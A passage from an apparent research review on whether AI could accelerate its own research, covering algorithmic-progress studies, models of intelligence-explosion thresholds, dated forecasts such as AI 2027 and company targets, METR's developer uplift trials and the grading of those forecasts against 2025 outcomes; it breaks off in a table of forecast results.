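In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations to find out where this gain came from. Most of the changes they tested saved less than half the computation. Together, the changes made a modern model 7.9 times as efficient as an older one, less than the 21.7 times expected from multiplying the separate gains, so the innovations overlap. Even after allowing generously for changes they could not test, they estimated less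 than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

Most of the missing gain seems to come from two changes whose value grows with the size of the training run. The larger is the switch from the LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one piece at a time, to the transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2017 and language models still use. In these experiments, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy target and about a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the advantage is 352-fold. The other change, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, contributes another factor of 3.7. Together, the two changes make up 88% of the roughly 3,360-fold total gain that Gundlach and colleagues account for, measured on a logarithmic scale, where every doubling counts equally.

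The rate of software progress therefore depends on the baseline. If a company uses the same modern transformer design every year but trains it with more and more computation, its software appears to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM but not at all relative to a basic transformer.

An intelligence explosion on fixed hardware could not rely on gains that depend on increasing scale. Tadepalli puts the part of Gundlach and colleagues' gain that does not depend on scale at about 9% a year. Research staff grew about 2.4-fold a year, so using only this part would give an r of about 0.1. This shows how much r can change depending on which gains are counted, but 0.1 is surely too low, because a company with a large fixed stock of chips could still discover a design that suits large scales and get the whole benefit at once.

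Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which capability equals training computation multiplied by the smaller of software quality and training computation. With computation fixed at 100 units, better software raises capability until software quality also reaches 100, after which capability stays at 10,000. They also suggest, more hopefully, that companies may have found algorithms that suit large scales because they were planning to build larger models, and that researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for other kinds of algorithms.

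The largest model in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, so the figures for 2023 rest on a very long extrapolation. Gundlach and colleagues did not test training data, and they left out the reasoning models that came later. The 2024 study found only negligible changes in how efficiency grows with scale, but it relied on fitting curves to published results. Controlled experiments are a more direct way to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of more computing power.

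Data could also be a limit. GovAI expects the supply of text on the internet to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. AI can produce its own training material in fields where a computer can quickly check the answer, such as mathematics, programming and much of AI research. Biology is different because feedback often has to come from slow, expensive experiments. Cunningham and colleagues add that AI could help build new practice tasks.

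### A threshold in terms of benchmark scores

Cunningham and colleagues set out in September 2026 to express the condition for a self-sustaining acceleration, with staff and computation held fixed, in quantities that companies could measure. Their condition multiplies three responses:

(software gained from research effort) × (research effort gained from AI capability) × (AI capability gained from software) > 1

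Each of the three terms is an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. The first is r, which they set at about 1 because software efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. They estimate the third at 6.5, with capability measured by the exponential of the Epoch Capabilities Index. There is almost no direct evidence for the second. For the product to exceed 1, each additional point on the index has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

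To see how close AI is to this threshold, they looked at the 16-point gain from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to Opus 4.8. If AI made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive over that period, as the company's staff poll suggested, each point raised productivity by about 9%. Meeting the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold rise. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is too high, and on Redwood Research's guess of 1.55x, each point raised productivity by less than 3%.

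But these are averages, and the most recent points were probably worth more than the early ones. Cunningham and colleagues think the return has been rising and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. GovAI, which relies on their calculation, thinks gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

Crossing this threshold need not lead to a lasting explosion. If AI can improve only some of the processes involved in training a model, the others limit overall progress, as in Amdahl's law. Progress would then speed up briefly and stall until AI could improve those processes too. Some processes are also close to their natural limits. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

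The acceleration could also be narrow, with AI getting rapidly better at the skills that improve algorithms, where success is easy to check, but not much better at other work in the economy. On the other hand, the three-part condition leaves out money. More capable AI brings in revenue, which pays for more chips and data, and this could keep progress accelerating even if the software loop is too weak alone. Cunningham and colleagues expect this larger loop to be slower.

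### Capability and efficiency

Tadepalli objects that the standard equation treats research effort as a single quantity, so that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model, published in October 2026, instead divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much work a chip delivers on those tasks.

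An explosion requires both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does its own tasks almost instantly, but research is held up by the tasks people still do. If only capability improves, AI can take on more tasks, but the same chips are split among them, so the total supply of automated labour does not grow. Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, and the lower one determines whether progress accelerates in the long run.

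Tadepalli estimated capability returns from METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks behind them. By this estimate, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the research work that people still have to do. This gives returns of 3.45, far above the threshold, although the 95% interval runs from 0.60 to 8.22. The estimate depends on METR's tasks representing AI research well, which is doubtful. Efficiency returns are much closer to the threshold, at 1.07.

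Tadepalli then drew random values for all the inputs from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Tadepalli stresses that this figure depends on the ranges chosen, so it is not the probability of an explosion. A more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker side in 80% of the draws. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

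The model leaves out experiments, so it can't represent Whitfill and Wu's bottleneck. It also treats superhuman research taste only as greater efficiency at an existing task. This could understate the effect of an AI that reliably chose better research directions than any person.

### Delay and sharing between companies

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, compares AI self-improvement to a chain reaction, as Yudkowsky did in 2013. To get a reproduction number, Burtsev takes the rise in research productivity that a small improvement in AI makes possible, multiplies it by the share that survives review, testing and the other steps on the way into the next model, and divides by the rate at which research gets harder. As with Yudkowsky's *k*, the threshold is 1. If the whole gain survives and Jones's equation holds, the reproduction number equals r.

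Burtsev adds the delay before an improvement results in a better research tool. If the number is 1.2 and the delay is 6 months, an extra gain needs at least 23 months to double, however many researchers and chips the company has. Halving the delay would halve that minimum.

In this model, adding staff and chips speeds up progress but does not change the reproduction number. A steep rise in benchmark scores therefore does not prove that the loop is amplifying itself, and a loop whose reproduction number has just passed 1 may look like ordinary progress for some time. Amplification can also be temporary, because the number falls back below 1 if research gets hard enough.

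The number for the whole field can be higher than the number for any one company. Suppose each of two companies retains 0.7 of its own improvement from one generation to the next and picks up 0.4 of its rival's, through published research, shared software or staff who change jobs. Neither could sustain the loop alone, but if both improve by one unit, each gets 1.1 units in the next generation, and the gains grow. Burtsev's scenarios are illustrations, not forecasts, and nobody has yet measured how much of an improvement passes between real companies.

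## Forecasts with dates, 2024 and 2025

Most growth models describe what happens once AI does the research, but not when it will reach that point. In 2024 and 2025, several forecasters and companies gave dates. A few also predicted how much faster research would be by a particular month. These predictions are more useful because people can check them without waiting for an intelligence explosion.

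### Counting orders of magnitude

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. He measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, of effective compute. He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or a factor of about 3.2. Together, these would multiply effective compute by about ten every year and by about 10,000 in four years.

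Aschenbrenner based his forecast of ability on the four years between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4, comparing the progress to the step from a preschooler to a smart high-school student. If effective compute kept growing at a similar pace, he expected another jump of about that size by the end of 2027. He added gains from what he called "unhobbling," or letting a model use abilities it already has, for instance by giving it tools or more time to work through a problem. He concluded that it was "strikingly plausible" that models could do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027.

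The growth rates are the stronger part of this argument. Aschenbrenner infers ability from effective compute by comparing models to schoolchildren, but that comparison doesn't show how many orders of magnitude separate a high-school student from an AI researcher. Effective compute could therefore grow as he predicted without producing an automated researcher by the date he forecast.

If it did, he thought the chips available by 2027 could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. He didn't expect research to speed up in proportion, since the automated researchers would have to share limited compute for experiments. But he expected them to fit a decade of algorithmic progress, or five orders of magnitude, into a year or less. With hardware growing as before, effective compute would rise by 5.5 orders of magnitude in that year instead of 1.

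### The scenario of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the same story month by month. The AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published the scenario on 3 April 2025. In it, models named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on take over more and more of the research at a fictional company, OpenBrain.

For each period, Kokotajlo and colleagues gave an AI R&D progress multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means that OpenBrain makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it, including time spent waiting for experiments. The multiplier covers only software progress (better algorithms), not growth in hardware, so AI capabilities as a whole speed up by less. If software accounts for half of all progress, a software multiplier of 1.9 makes capabilities advance only 1.45 times as fast.

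In *AI 2027* the software multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and reaches 1.9 by the end of that year, a figure from the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). Early in 2027 the latest version of Agent-1 could double the pace, and the new Agent-2 triples it. In March 2027 Agent-3 becomes a superhuman coder, able to do any coding task as well as the company's best engineer, but much faster and more cheaply. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of it, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times human speed. The multiplier rises only to 4, because experiments still take time and extra coding helps less and less. It reaches 10 by the middle of the year, once AI does most of the research.

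In their notes, Kokotajlo and colleagues also predicted that coding agents would score 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults. They expected a score of 1.3 by early 2026 on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. That score would match top human experts given eight hours. These scores are far easier to check than the multiplier, but they are a less direct measure of how fast research is going. The AI Futures Project used these predictions in grading its own scenario, and put the pace of progress in 2025 at roughly 65% of what the scenario had predicted.

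### Where the multipliers came from

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, estimated a software multiplier for each of four milestones. They also estimated how long people alone, with a fixed supply of chips, would need to get from one milestone to the next. A simulation then combined the two estimates. For example, if people alone would need four years for a step and the multiplier rises from 5 to 25 along the way, the step takes about four months.

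| Milestone | Software multiplier | Years to next milestone, humans alone | Median date if the first arrives in March 2027 (80% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 5 | 4, with a 15% chance of 0 | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 25 | 19 | July 2027 (March 2027 to March 2028) |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 250 | 95 | November 2027 (May 2027 to 2034) |
| Artificial superintelligence | 2,000 | none given | April 2028 (June 2027 to after 2100) |

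The superhuman coder's multiplier is 5 here and 4 in the scenario, a difference well within the uncertainty. To reach 5, Kokotajlo and Lifland supposed that coding becomes about 100 times faster while everything else stays slow, and asked how a laboratory would use the extra speed. Their largest factor comes from concentrating chips on the best project. Today, giving one team all of a company's computation instead of a fifth of it might speed that team up by only 50%, because the chips would sit idle while people wrote the next code. They thought that with instant coding the team could go nearly five times as fast, and they put the gain for the whole company at a factor of 1.5 to 3. Smaller experiments and less waste each contribute a factor of 1.2 to 2, and more elaborate experiments a factor of 1.1 to 1.5. They then took off up to a fifth because identical copies of one model would share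 blind spots. The product is 5.8, which they lowered to 5.

Each of these factors is a guess. The method gave a multiplier of 417 for the next milestone, the superhuman AI researcher. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought this was too high and used two calculations based on small surveys instead.

One of these calculations starts with human researchers sped up 30-fold. They would have a thirtieth of the computation for each hour of their own time. The forecasters thought this would cut their pace to about 22% of what it would otherwise be, leaving a sevenfold gain. Having 30 times as many researchers multiplies this by 3, and raising everyone to the level of the best multiplies it by another 2.5. Loss of diversity roughly halves the product, to 26. The other calculation starts from a survey of five current or former employees of frontier companies, whose answers averaged a fivefold speed-up in overall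 progress if everyone had 30 copies working 30 times as fast. Doubling this to convert it to software progress, and multiplying by the same 2.5, gives about 24.

Kokotajlo and Lifland were surprised that the two results agreed so closely, and chose 25. The agreement is weaker support than it looks because both calculations use the same factor of 2.5, which comes from asking eight friends at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster their company would move if everyone were as good as its best people. The 22% started as the answer to a poll of six safety researchers, which the forecasters then adjusted by judgement. Davidson and Houlden also imagined 30 copies of each researcher working at 30 times the speed, but their copies were only as able as the people they replaced. Their median estimate was 8.

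The multipliers of 250 and 2,000 come from extrapolating the difference between ordinary and excellent human researchers far beyond the human range. No measurement before 2027 could do much to confirm or refute them.

### The scenario's year and its authors' medians

In a note added to the scenario in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one, but that their medians were later. They therefore did not think that superhuman coders would probably exist by the end of 2027. If 2027 has a 20% chance and no other year has more than 15%, it is the mode even if most of the probability lies after it.

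When *AI 2027* was published, its authors' medians for the superhuman coder ranged from 2028 to 2030. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Eli Lifland's was 2031, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. Kokotajlo's median had been 2027 when the team began writing in January 2024, and he moved it to 2028 two months before publication.

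Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) explain their dates in *Timelines Forecast*. Their simpler method extrapolates METR's time horizons to the level a superhuman coder would need. In March 2025 the best model could do 15-minute tasks with 80% reliability, and they assumed this horizon was doubling every 4.5 months. Jurkovic's central estimate of the horizon needed was a month and a half of work and Lifland's was ten years, but the method gave both a median of 2027.

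The two agreed on the date partly because both gave substantial weight to a trend in which doublings get shorter. With steady doublings, the horizon would reach Jurkovic's requirement around the end of 2028 and Lifland's in spring 2031, before any allowance for AI's help with research. But Lifland gave a 45% chance, and Jurkovic 40%, to each doubling taking 10% less time than the one before. The forecasters had reasons for expecting this, among them that someone who can already do one-month projects may not find two-month projects much harder. If doublings do shorten this way, the dates move up to August 2027 and April 2028. Any number of doublings would then fit within 45 months, so the horizon in the model becomes infinite before the end of 2028 and would meet any requirement by then.

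Lifland revised this model in May 2025, a month after publication, and its median moved to 2029. The project later found a bug in the code for its other, more complicated method. In one example, AI multiplies the pace of progress by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives. The multiplier halfway there should have been 1.87, but the code produced 3.06. Fixing the bug made that method's median about nine months later. Lifland's overall forecast in April 2025, which allowed for the models being wrong, had a median of 2030, while three professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch had a combined median of 2033.

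### METR's pilot survey

METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked a wider group about acceleration and published the results in August 2025. The sample was still small, with eight people experienced in AI research or AI forecasting and ten superforecasters (people with outstanding records on general forecasting questions).

The main question was how likely effective compute was to grow by as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. At that rate, progress that used to take a year would take four months. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

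This test is harder than "threefold" may suggest, because effective compute includes hardware, and both groups thought a large acceleration in the growth of physical computing was unlikely. If hardware keeps to its old pace and software accounts for half of progress, software has to advance five times as fast to triple the overall pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave the same multiplier to a superhuman coder. The two years must also end before 2029, so they can start no later than the beginning of 2027.

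METR then asked how the answers would change if AI systems outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' median barely changed, at 20.5%. Neither group would have changed its forecasts much if AI beat people at RE-Bench's day-long tasks, since many already expected that by 2027. The experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

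The groups disagreed more about consequences. The superforecasters gave median probabilities below 0.5% for events such as a doubling of the world's energy use within a year or a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, while the experts gave medians above 18%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed a threefold acceleration, but the gap remained. METR warns that some of its aggregate figures are fragile because participants differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. The medians for acceleration suggest that well-informed people in mid-2025 took the possibility seriously but mostly thought it unlikely.

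### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) is based on interviews in August and September 2025 with 25 researchers who build or study AI systems, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at frontier companies, and another four had done so before. Nine were academics, including five doctoral students, and the other five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits. Ten of the 25 came through personal contacts and recommendations, so the sample probably leans towards people who were already interested in the subject.

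Twenty of the 25 researchers counted the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They broadly agreed on the first steps, with AI getting better at coding, then handling parts of research under human direction, and eventually running whole research cycles. They disagreed about whether steady improvement would be enough to get there. Researchers at frontier companies mostly expected that it would, while academics more often thought that something fundamental was missing, such as the ability to produce or recognise a truly new idea. *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (Field, 2026) reports that 12 of the 21 who gave a clear view expected existing trends to continue until AI could match human AI researchers. Sixteen of the 25 voiced doubts at some point about explosive growth, although only two clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement.

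The interviewees explained the split in several ways. Believers tend to join the companies, and people inside have seen earlier predictions of failure turn out wrong. The companies also need to impress investors, while professors who talk about an intelligence explosion risk looking like cranks. These explanations don't settle who is right, because people who work close to the systems have both better information and a stronger motive to believe in them.

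The milestones they named are more useful for checking. The most common were about coding, and one professor suggested 10,000 lines of entirely correct code. A researcher at a frontier company wanted to see a time horizon of 40 hours, which he thought might take another five doublings, or until spring 2027 at the four-month doubling time he was using. Others proposed a tenfold uplift for AI researchers, an AI that trains a 7-billion-parameter model with very little human help, and a new post-training method that an AI both invents and shows to work at 30 billion parameters. One looked for better scores on tests of judging research ideas in unfamiliar areas.

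Field revisited the list in August 2026 and found that AI had passed some of the tests on it. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had announced models that matched top human performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The Japanese company Sakana AI had built a system whose papers had passed peer review at workshops. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, had set up an agent that changes a model's training code, runs the training, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. The Olympiad result is the least informative of these because one interviewee was already citing it in 2025. Karpathy's agent comes closest to what the nonprofit researcher who proposed the 7-billion-parameter test had in mind, which was a demonstration that AI can run the loop at all, however unreliably, but it doesn't show that the loop speeds up work at the frontier.

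Models came close to the 40-hour horizon on or ahead of schedule. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists the best horizon as 40 minutes in 2024, about 6 hours in 2025, and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 early in 2026. Reaching 40 hours would take less than two more doublings, though confirming it would require longer tasks than METR has. The tenfold uplift was further off, since Anthropic's staff estimated their own gain at about fourfold in March 2026.

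### Company targets

On 28 October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced internal goals of "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". He added, "We may totally fail at this goal."

OpenAI later defined a research intern as a system that carries out clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. This is much less demanding than automated research, since people still choose and define the tasks. The definition also covers only what the system can do, not how much it speeds up anyone's work, so OpenAI could meet the target without greatly affecting the pace of progress. In early September 2026, as the first target date arrived, OpenAI published two posts on its use of AI to speed up its own research (Fortune, 2026).

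Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a prediction with a much shorter deadline at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. He thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months. He did not say whose code he meant. At Anthropic, Claude was writing more than 80% of merged code by May 2026, eight months after the end of his first window, but the share across all the world's programmers was surely lower. Even if a forecast of this kind were correct, it would not show how much AI speeds up AI research.

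Anthropic also told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in most fields. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* criticizes the prediction for being imprecise and lacking intermediate steps that anyone could check. Using its own more exact definition, Redwood Research put the chance at around 6%. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was even vaguer, saying in 2025 that an automated AI researcher was a few years away.

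### The forecasts side by side

| Forecast and when it was made | Due | Quantity predicted | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | to end of 2027 | Effective compute grows tenfold a year | Estimates of training computation and algorithmic efficiency |
| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | 2027 | Models can do an AI researcher's work | Whether a company can hand over a whole research job |
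| Aschenbrenner, June 2024 | after automation | A decade of algorithmic progress in a year or less | Fall in the computation needed for a fixed level of performance |
| Amodei, March 2025 | June to September 2025; March 2026 | AI writes 90% of code; then possibly almost all | Share of merged code, at a stated set of companies |
| Anthropic, March 2025 | late 2026 or early 2027 | AI with Nobel-level ability in most fields | Expert judgement, after agreeing on a definition |
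| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | early 2026; end of 2026; March 2027 | Software progress 1.5, 1.9 and 4 times as fast | Uplift trials and staff surveys, converted to software progress |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, April 2025 | mid-2025; early 2026 | 85% on SWE-bench Verified; 1.3 on RE-Bench | Published scores |
| Lifland and Jurkovic, April 2025 | medians of 2030 and 2028 | Superhuman coder | Time horizons, then tests on a company's own coding work |
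| Participants in METR's pilot, August 2025 | before 2029 | 20% (experts) and 8% (superforecasters) for a threefold acceleration over two years | Growth in effective compute compared with 2018 to 2024 |
| A researcher interviewed by Field and colleagues, 2025 | about spring 2027 | Time horizon of 40 hours | A set of tasks longer than METR's |
| OpenAI, October 2025 | September 2026 | Automated research intern | Success on well-defined tasks that take a researcher several days |
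| OpenAI, October 2025 | March 2028 | Automated AI researcher | Whether AI completes research projects without human direction |

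## The shortfall of 2025 and how it was graded

When the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, nobody had good measurements of how much AI was speeding up skilled programmers. METR was already running a trial to measure this, and the results, published in July, were far below what almost everyone had expected. The AI Futures Project later lowered its estimate of how much AI had been helping when its scenario began.

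### METR's trial of experienced developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a trial with 16 open-source developers. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to do work they wanted done anyway, such as fixing bugs and adding features, in tasks of up to about two hours.

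Each developer first listed the jobs and predicted how long each would take with AI and without it. A simulated coin toss then determined whether the developer could use AI for each job. Earlier field studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, and AI can inflate both without anyone getting more done. In this study, the developers defined the jobs before they knew whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none. They mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

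The developers completed 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without. The jobs took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The raw difference was 34%, but the jobs randomly assigned to the AI group were slightly harder, judging by the developers' own predictions, and the 19% figure corrects for this.

| | Change in time with AI | As an uplift |
|---|---|---|
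| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 39% less | 1.64x |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Developers' forecast before each job | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate after the trial | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84x |

The fourth row matters most for interpreting later evidence, because much of what AI companies report about uplift comes from asking their staff. These developers had just spent months doing the same kind of work with and without AI, and still believed that AI had made them faster. They misjudged its contribution even though their predictions of how long a job would take correlated fairly well with how long it took (0.64 for jobs with AI and 0.59 for jobs without).

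METR's researchers watched screen recordings and labelled what the developers were doing, to within about ten seconds. With AI, the developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and sitting idle. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, which may partly explain why it felt faster.

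Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help. They also knew their projects extremely well, and the projects were large and complex. The AI was unreliable and lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. Inexperience with the tools looks like a weaker explanation. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but AI slowed those developers about as much as the rest, and nobody clearly improved over the first 30 to 50 hours of use.

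The trial was small, and the lower end of the confidence interval is close to no effect. It also tested AI in the setting where AI could help least, with people who already knew the code and had to meet strict standards. The result is compatible with large gains on new projects or in unfamiliar code. Engineers at AI companies also know their code well, but they write a lot of new code for experiments and can use better models earlier. So 0.84x is a poor estimate of uplift at those companies, but the trial is good evidence that self-reports can be wrong even about the direction of the effect.

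The slowdown was also unlikely to last. In preliminary tests on some of the same projects, Claude 3.7 Sonnet working alone could often write the core of a change, but it left out documentation or tests, or didn't follow the required style. Somewhat more reliable models could therefore have saved time on the same tasks.

### A follow-up that developers did not want to join

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that carry out whole tasks on their own. METR (2026) published results in February from more than 800 tasks by 57 developers. For the 10 who had also taken part in the first trial, AI cut the time by 18%, with a confidence interval from 38% less time to 9% more. For the 47 new developers, it cut the time by 4%, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. These are uplifts of about 1.22x and 1.04x, and both intervals include zero effect.

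METR thinks both figures are probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of those who expected the most from it refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten jobs that each take ten hours without AI. AI cuts the time by 5% on seven of them and by 50% on the other three. With AI, all ten take 81.5 hours instead of 100, an uplift of 1.23x. If the developer enters only the first seven in the trial, METR measures an uplift of 1.05x.

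*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found some support for this explanation in METR's data. AI sped up the jobs in the trial by 6% overall, but by 12% for those that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. The developers evidently had some idea of where AI would help, so it would probably have sped up the jobs they held back more than the ones they submitted, though nobody knows how much more.

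Another problem was that METR had reduced pay to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work by hand. Some never finished the jobs they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran an agent on one job while working on another, so they couldn't say how long either had taken.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that the newer models speed developers up materially, and that this kind of trial no longer measures the effect reliably. The direction of change between the trials is fairly convincing because the known biases mostly lower the speedup measured in the second trial. The size of the change is much less certain, and METR calls its data very weak evidence for it.

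METR (2026) also published a survey in May. Respondents thought that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's first trial, which was under way in March 2025, measured a slowdown, but the survey asked about value, which can rise without any gain in speed. METR's own staff gave lower answers than any other group, and METR suspects that they had in mind the gap between belief and measurement in its earlier results.

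### Grading *AI 2027*

In February 2026 the AI Futures Project compared its scenario with what had happened by the end of 2025. It expressed each result as a pace, where 1x means events were on schedule and 0.5x means they were moving half as fast. The overall pace was between 0.58x and 0.66x, depending on the averaging method, and the project summarised it as roughly 65%.

The average depends on how the predictions are grouped. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. Averaging all 15 gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The forecasters preferred to average within each category first, so that computing power counted only once. This seems reasonable, since most of their uncertainty is about what a given amount of computation can do, but it accounts for a good part of the reported shortfall.

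| Quantity | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Time horizon at 80% reliability | two versions of the forecast | 1.04x or 0.66x of the forecast pace |
| Leading company's annual revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead of the top company over its US rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

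SWE-bench Verified was the clearest miss. The best score was about 72% when the scenario came out, and the forecasters expected it to rise 13 percentage points within a few months. It rose 2.5 points in that time and had reached only about 81% by the end of the year.

The time horizon has two grades because the forecasters published an incorrect graph. Their April 2025 model produced many possible trajectories, some of which reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, as in the scenario. Actual horizons grew slightly faster than on a central trajectory from that group, which gives a pace of 1.04x. They grew more slowly than the steeper curve in the published graph, which gives a pace of 0.66x. The 0.66x grade is fairer to readers who relied on the graph, but the 1.04x grade is a better test of the model.

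Neither grade is much evidence about whether each doubling of the horizon will take less time than the last, as the model assumed. If horizons double every 4.5 months, two doublings take 9 months. If the second doubling takes 10% less time than the first, they take about 8.6 months. Nine months of data can hardly distinguish these cases, although they imply very different dates for a superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project's models also differ widely on what horizon would count as on schedule by the end of 2026. It is about three working weeks under the April 2025 model and about a year under the newer one.

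The forecasts for computing power held up well, with one possible exception in the size of training runs. The forecasters' best guess was that no company had done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in February 2025, but this is very uncertain because companies disclose so little.

Most of the descriptive predictions were accurate. As in the scenario, companies advertised agents as personal assistants but few people used them, while coding agents became much more useful. AI helped a lot with coding at the leading companies but less with other parts of research.

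### The miss on uplift

Uplift scored by far the worst, with a pace of about 0.17x. The forecasters think AI's help with research grew substantially in 2025, although this score alone suggests it barely grew.

In replies to readers, the AI Futures Project said it wrote *AI 2027* before METR's first trial came out and had set uplift too high for early 2025. By early 2026, the project thought uplift at the end of 2025 was about what it had originally estimated for the start of that year.

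Most of the low score comes from comparing a new estimate for late 2025 with a curve that started from the old estimate for early 2025. To use invented numbers, suppose a forecaster expects uplift to rise from 1.2x to 1.4x over a year, but new evidence later suggests that it rose from 1.0x to 1.2x. Uplift grew by the expected amount, but it only reached the forecast's starting point, so this method gives a pace of zero.

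This is a good reason not to read 0.17x as the speed at which uplift was growing. The miss still matters, because if uplift is lower than the forecasters thought, AI has contributed less to progress so far and uplift will take longer to reach any given threshold. The claim that uplift grew about as expected is also a judgement. METR's two trials support it, but they differed in participants, pay and tools, and the forecasters had no direct measurement of uplift across AI research as a whole. An Anthropic staff survey had found a median coding uplift of 2x, but the AI Futures Project took this to imply much less than 2x for software research, because experiments still have to wait for computation.

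In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, roughly 21 to 33 months after publication. The forecasters calculated that if progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, the same events would come 32 to 51 months after publication, between late 2027 and mid-2029. After they also allowed for slower growth in chips and staff, their estimate moved to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

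This calculation assumes that one pace applies to everything. But revenue and computing power had kept up with the scenario far better than uplift, and the fast part of the scenario depends on uplift. If uplift stayed low, revenue growth would still pay for more chips but would not produce the acceleration forecast for 2027. If uplift rose quickly, a 65% average from 2025 would understate the later pace. The forecasters doubted that even another year of data would let them say confidently whether the acceleration would begin in 2027.

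### How other forecasters did

Progress in 2025 fell short of the predictions in *AI 2027*, but this does not mean that forecasters in general expected too much of the year. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people had predicted AI progress to the end of 2025. Most had some experience in AI but were early in their careers, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. One might expect such a group to overestimate progress.

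| Measure at end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
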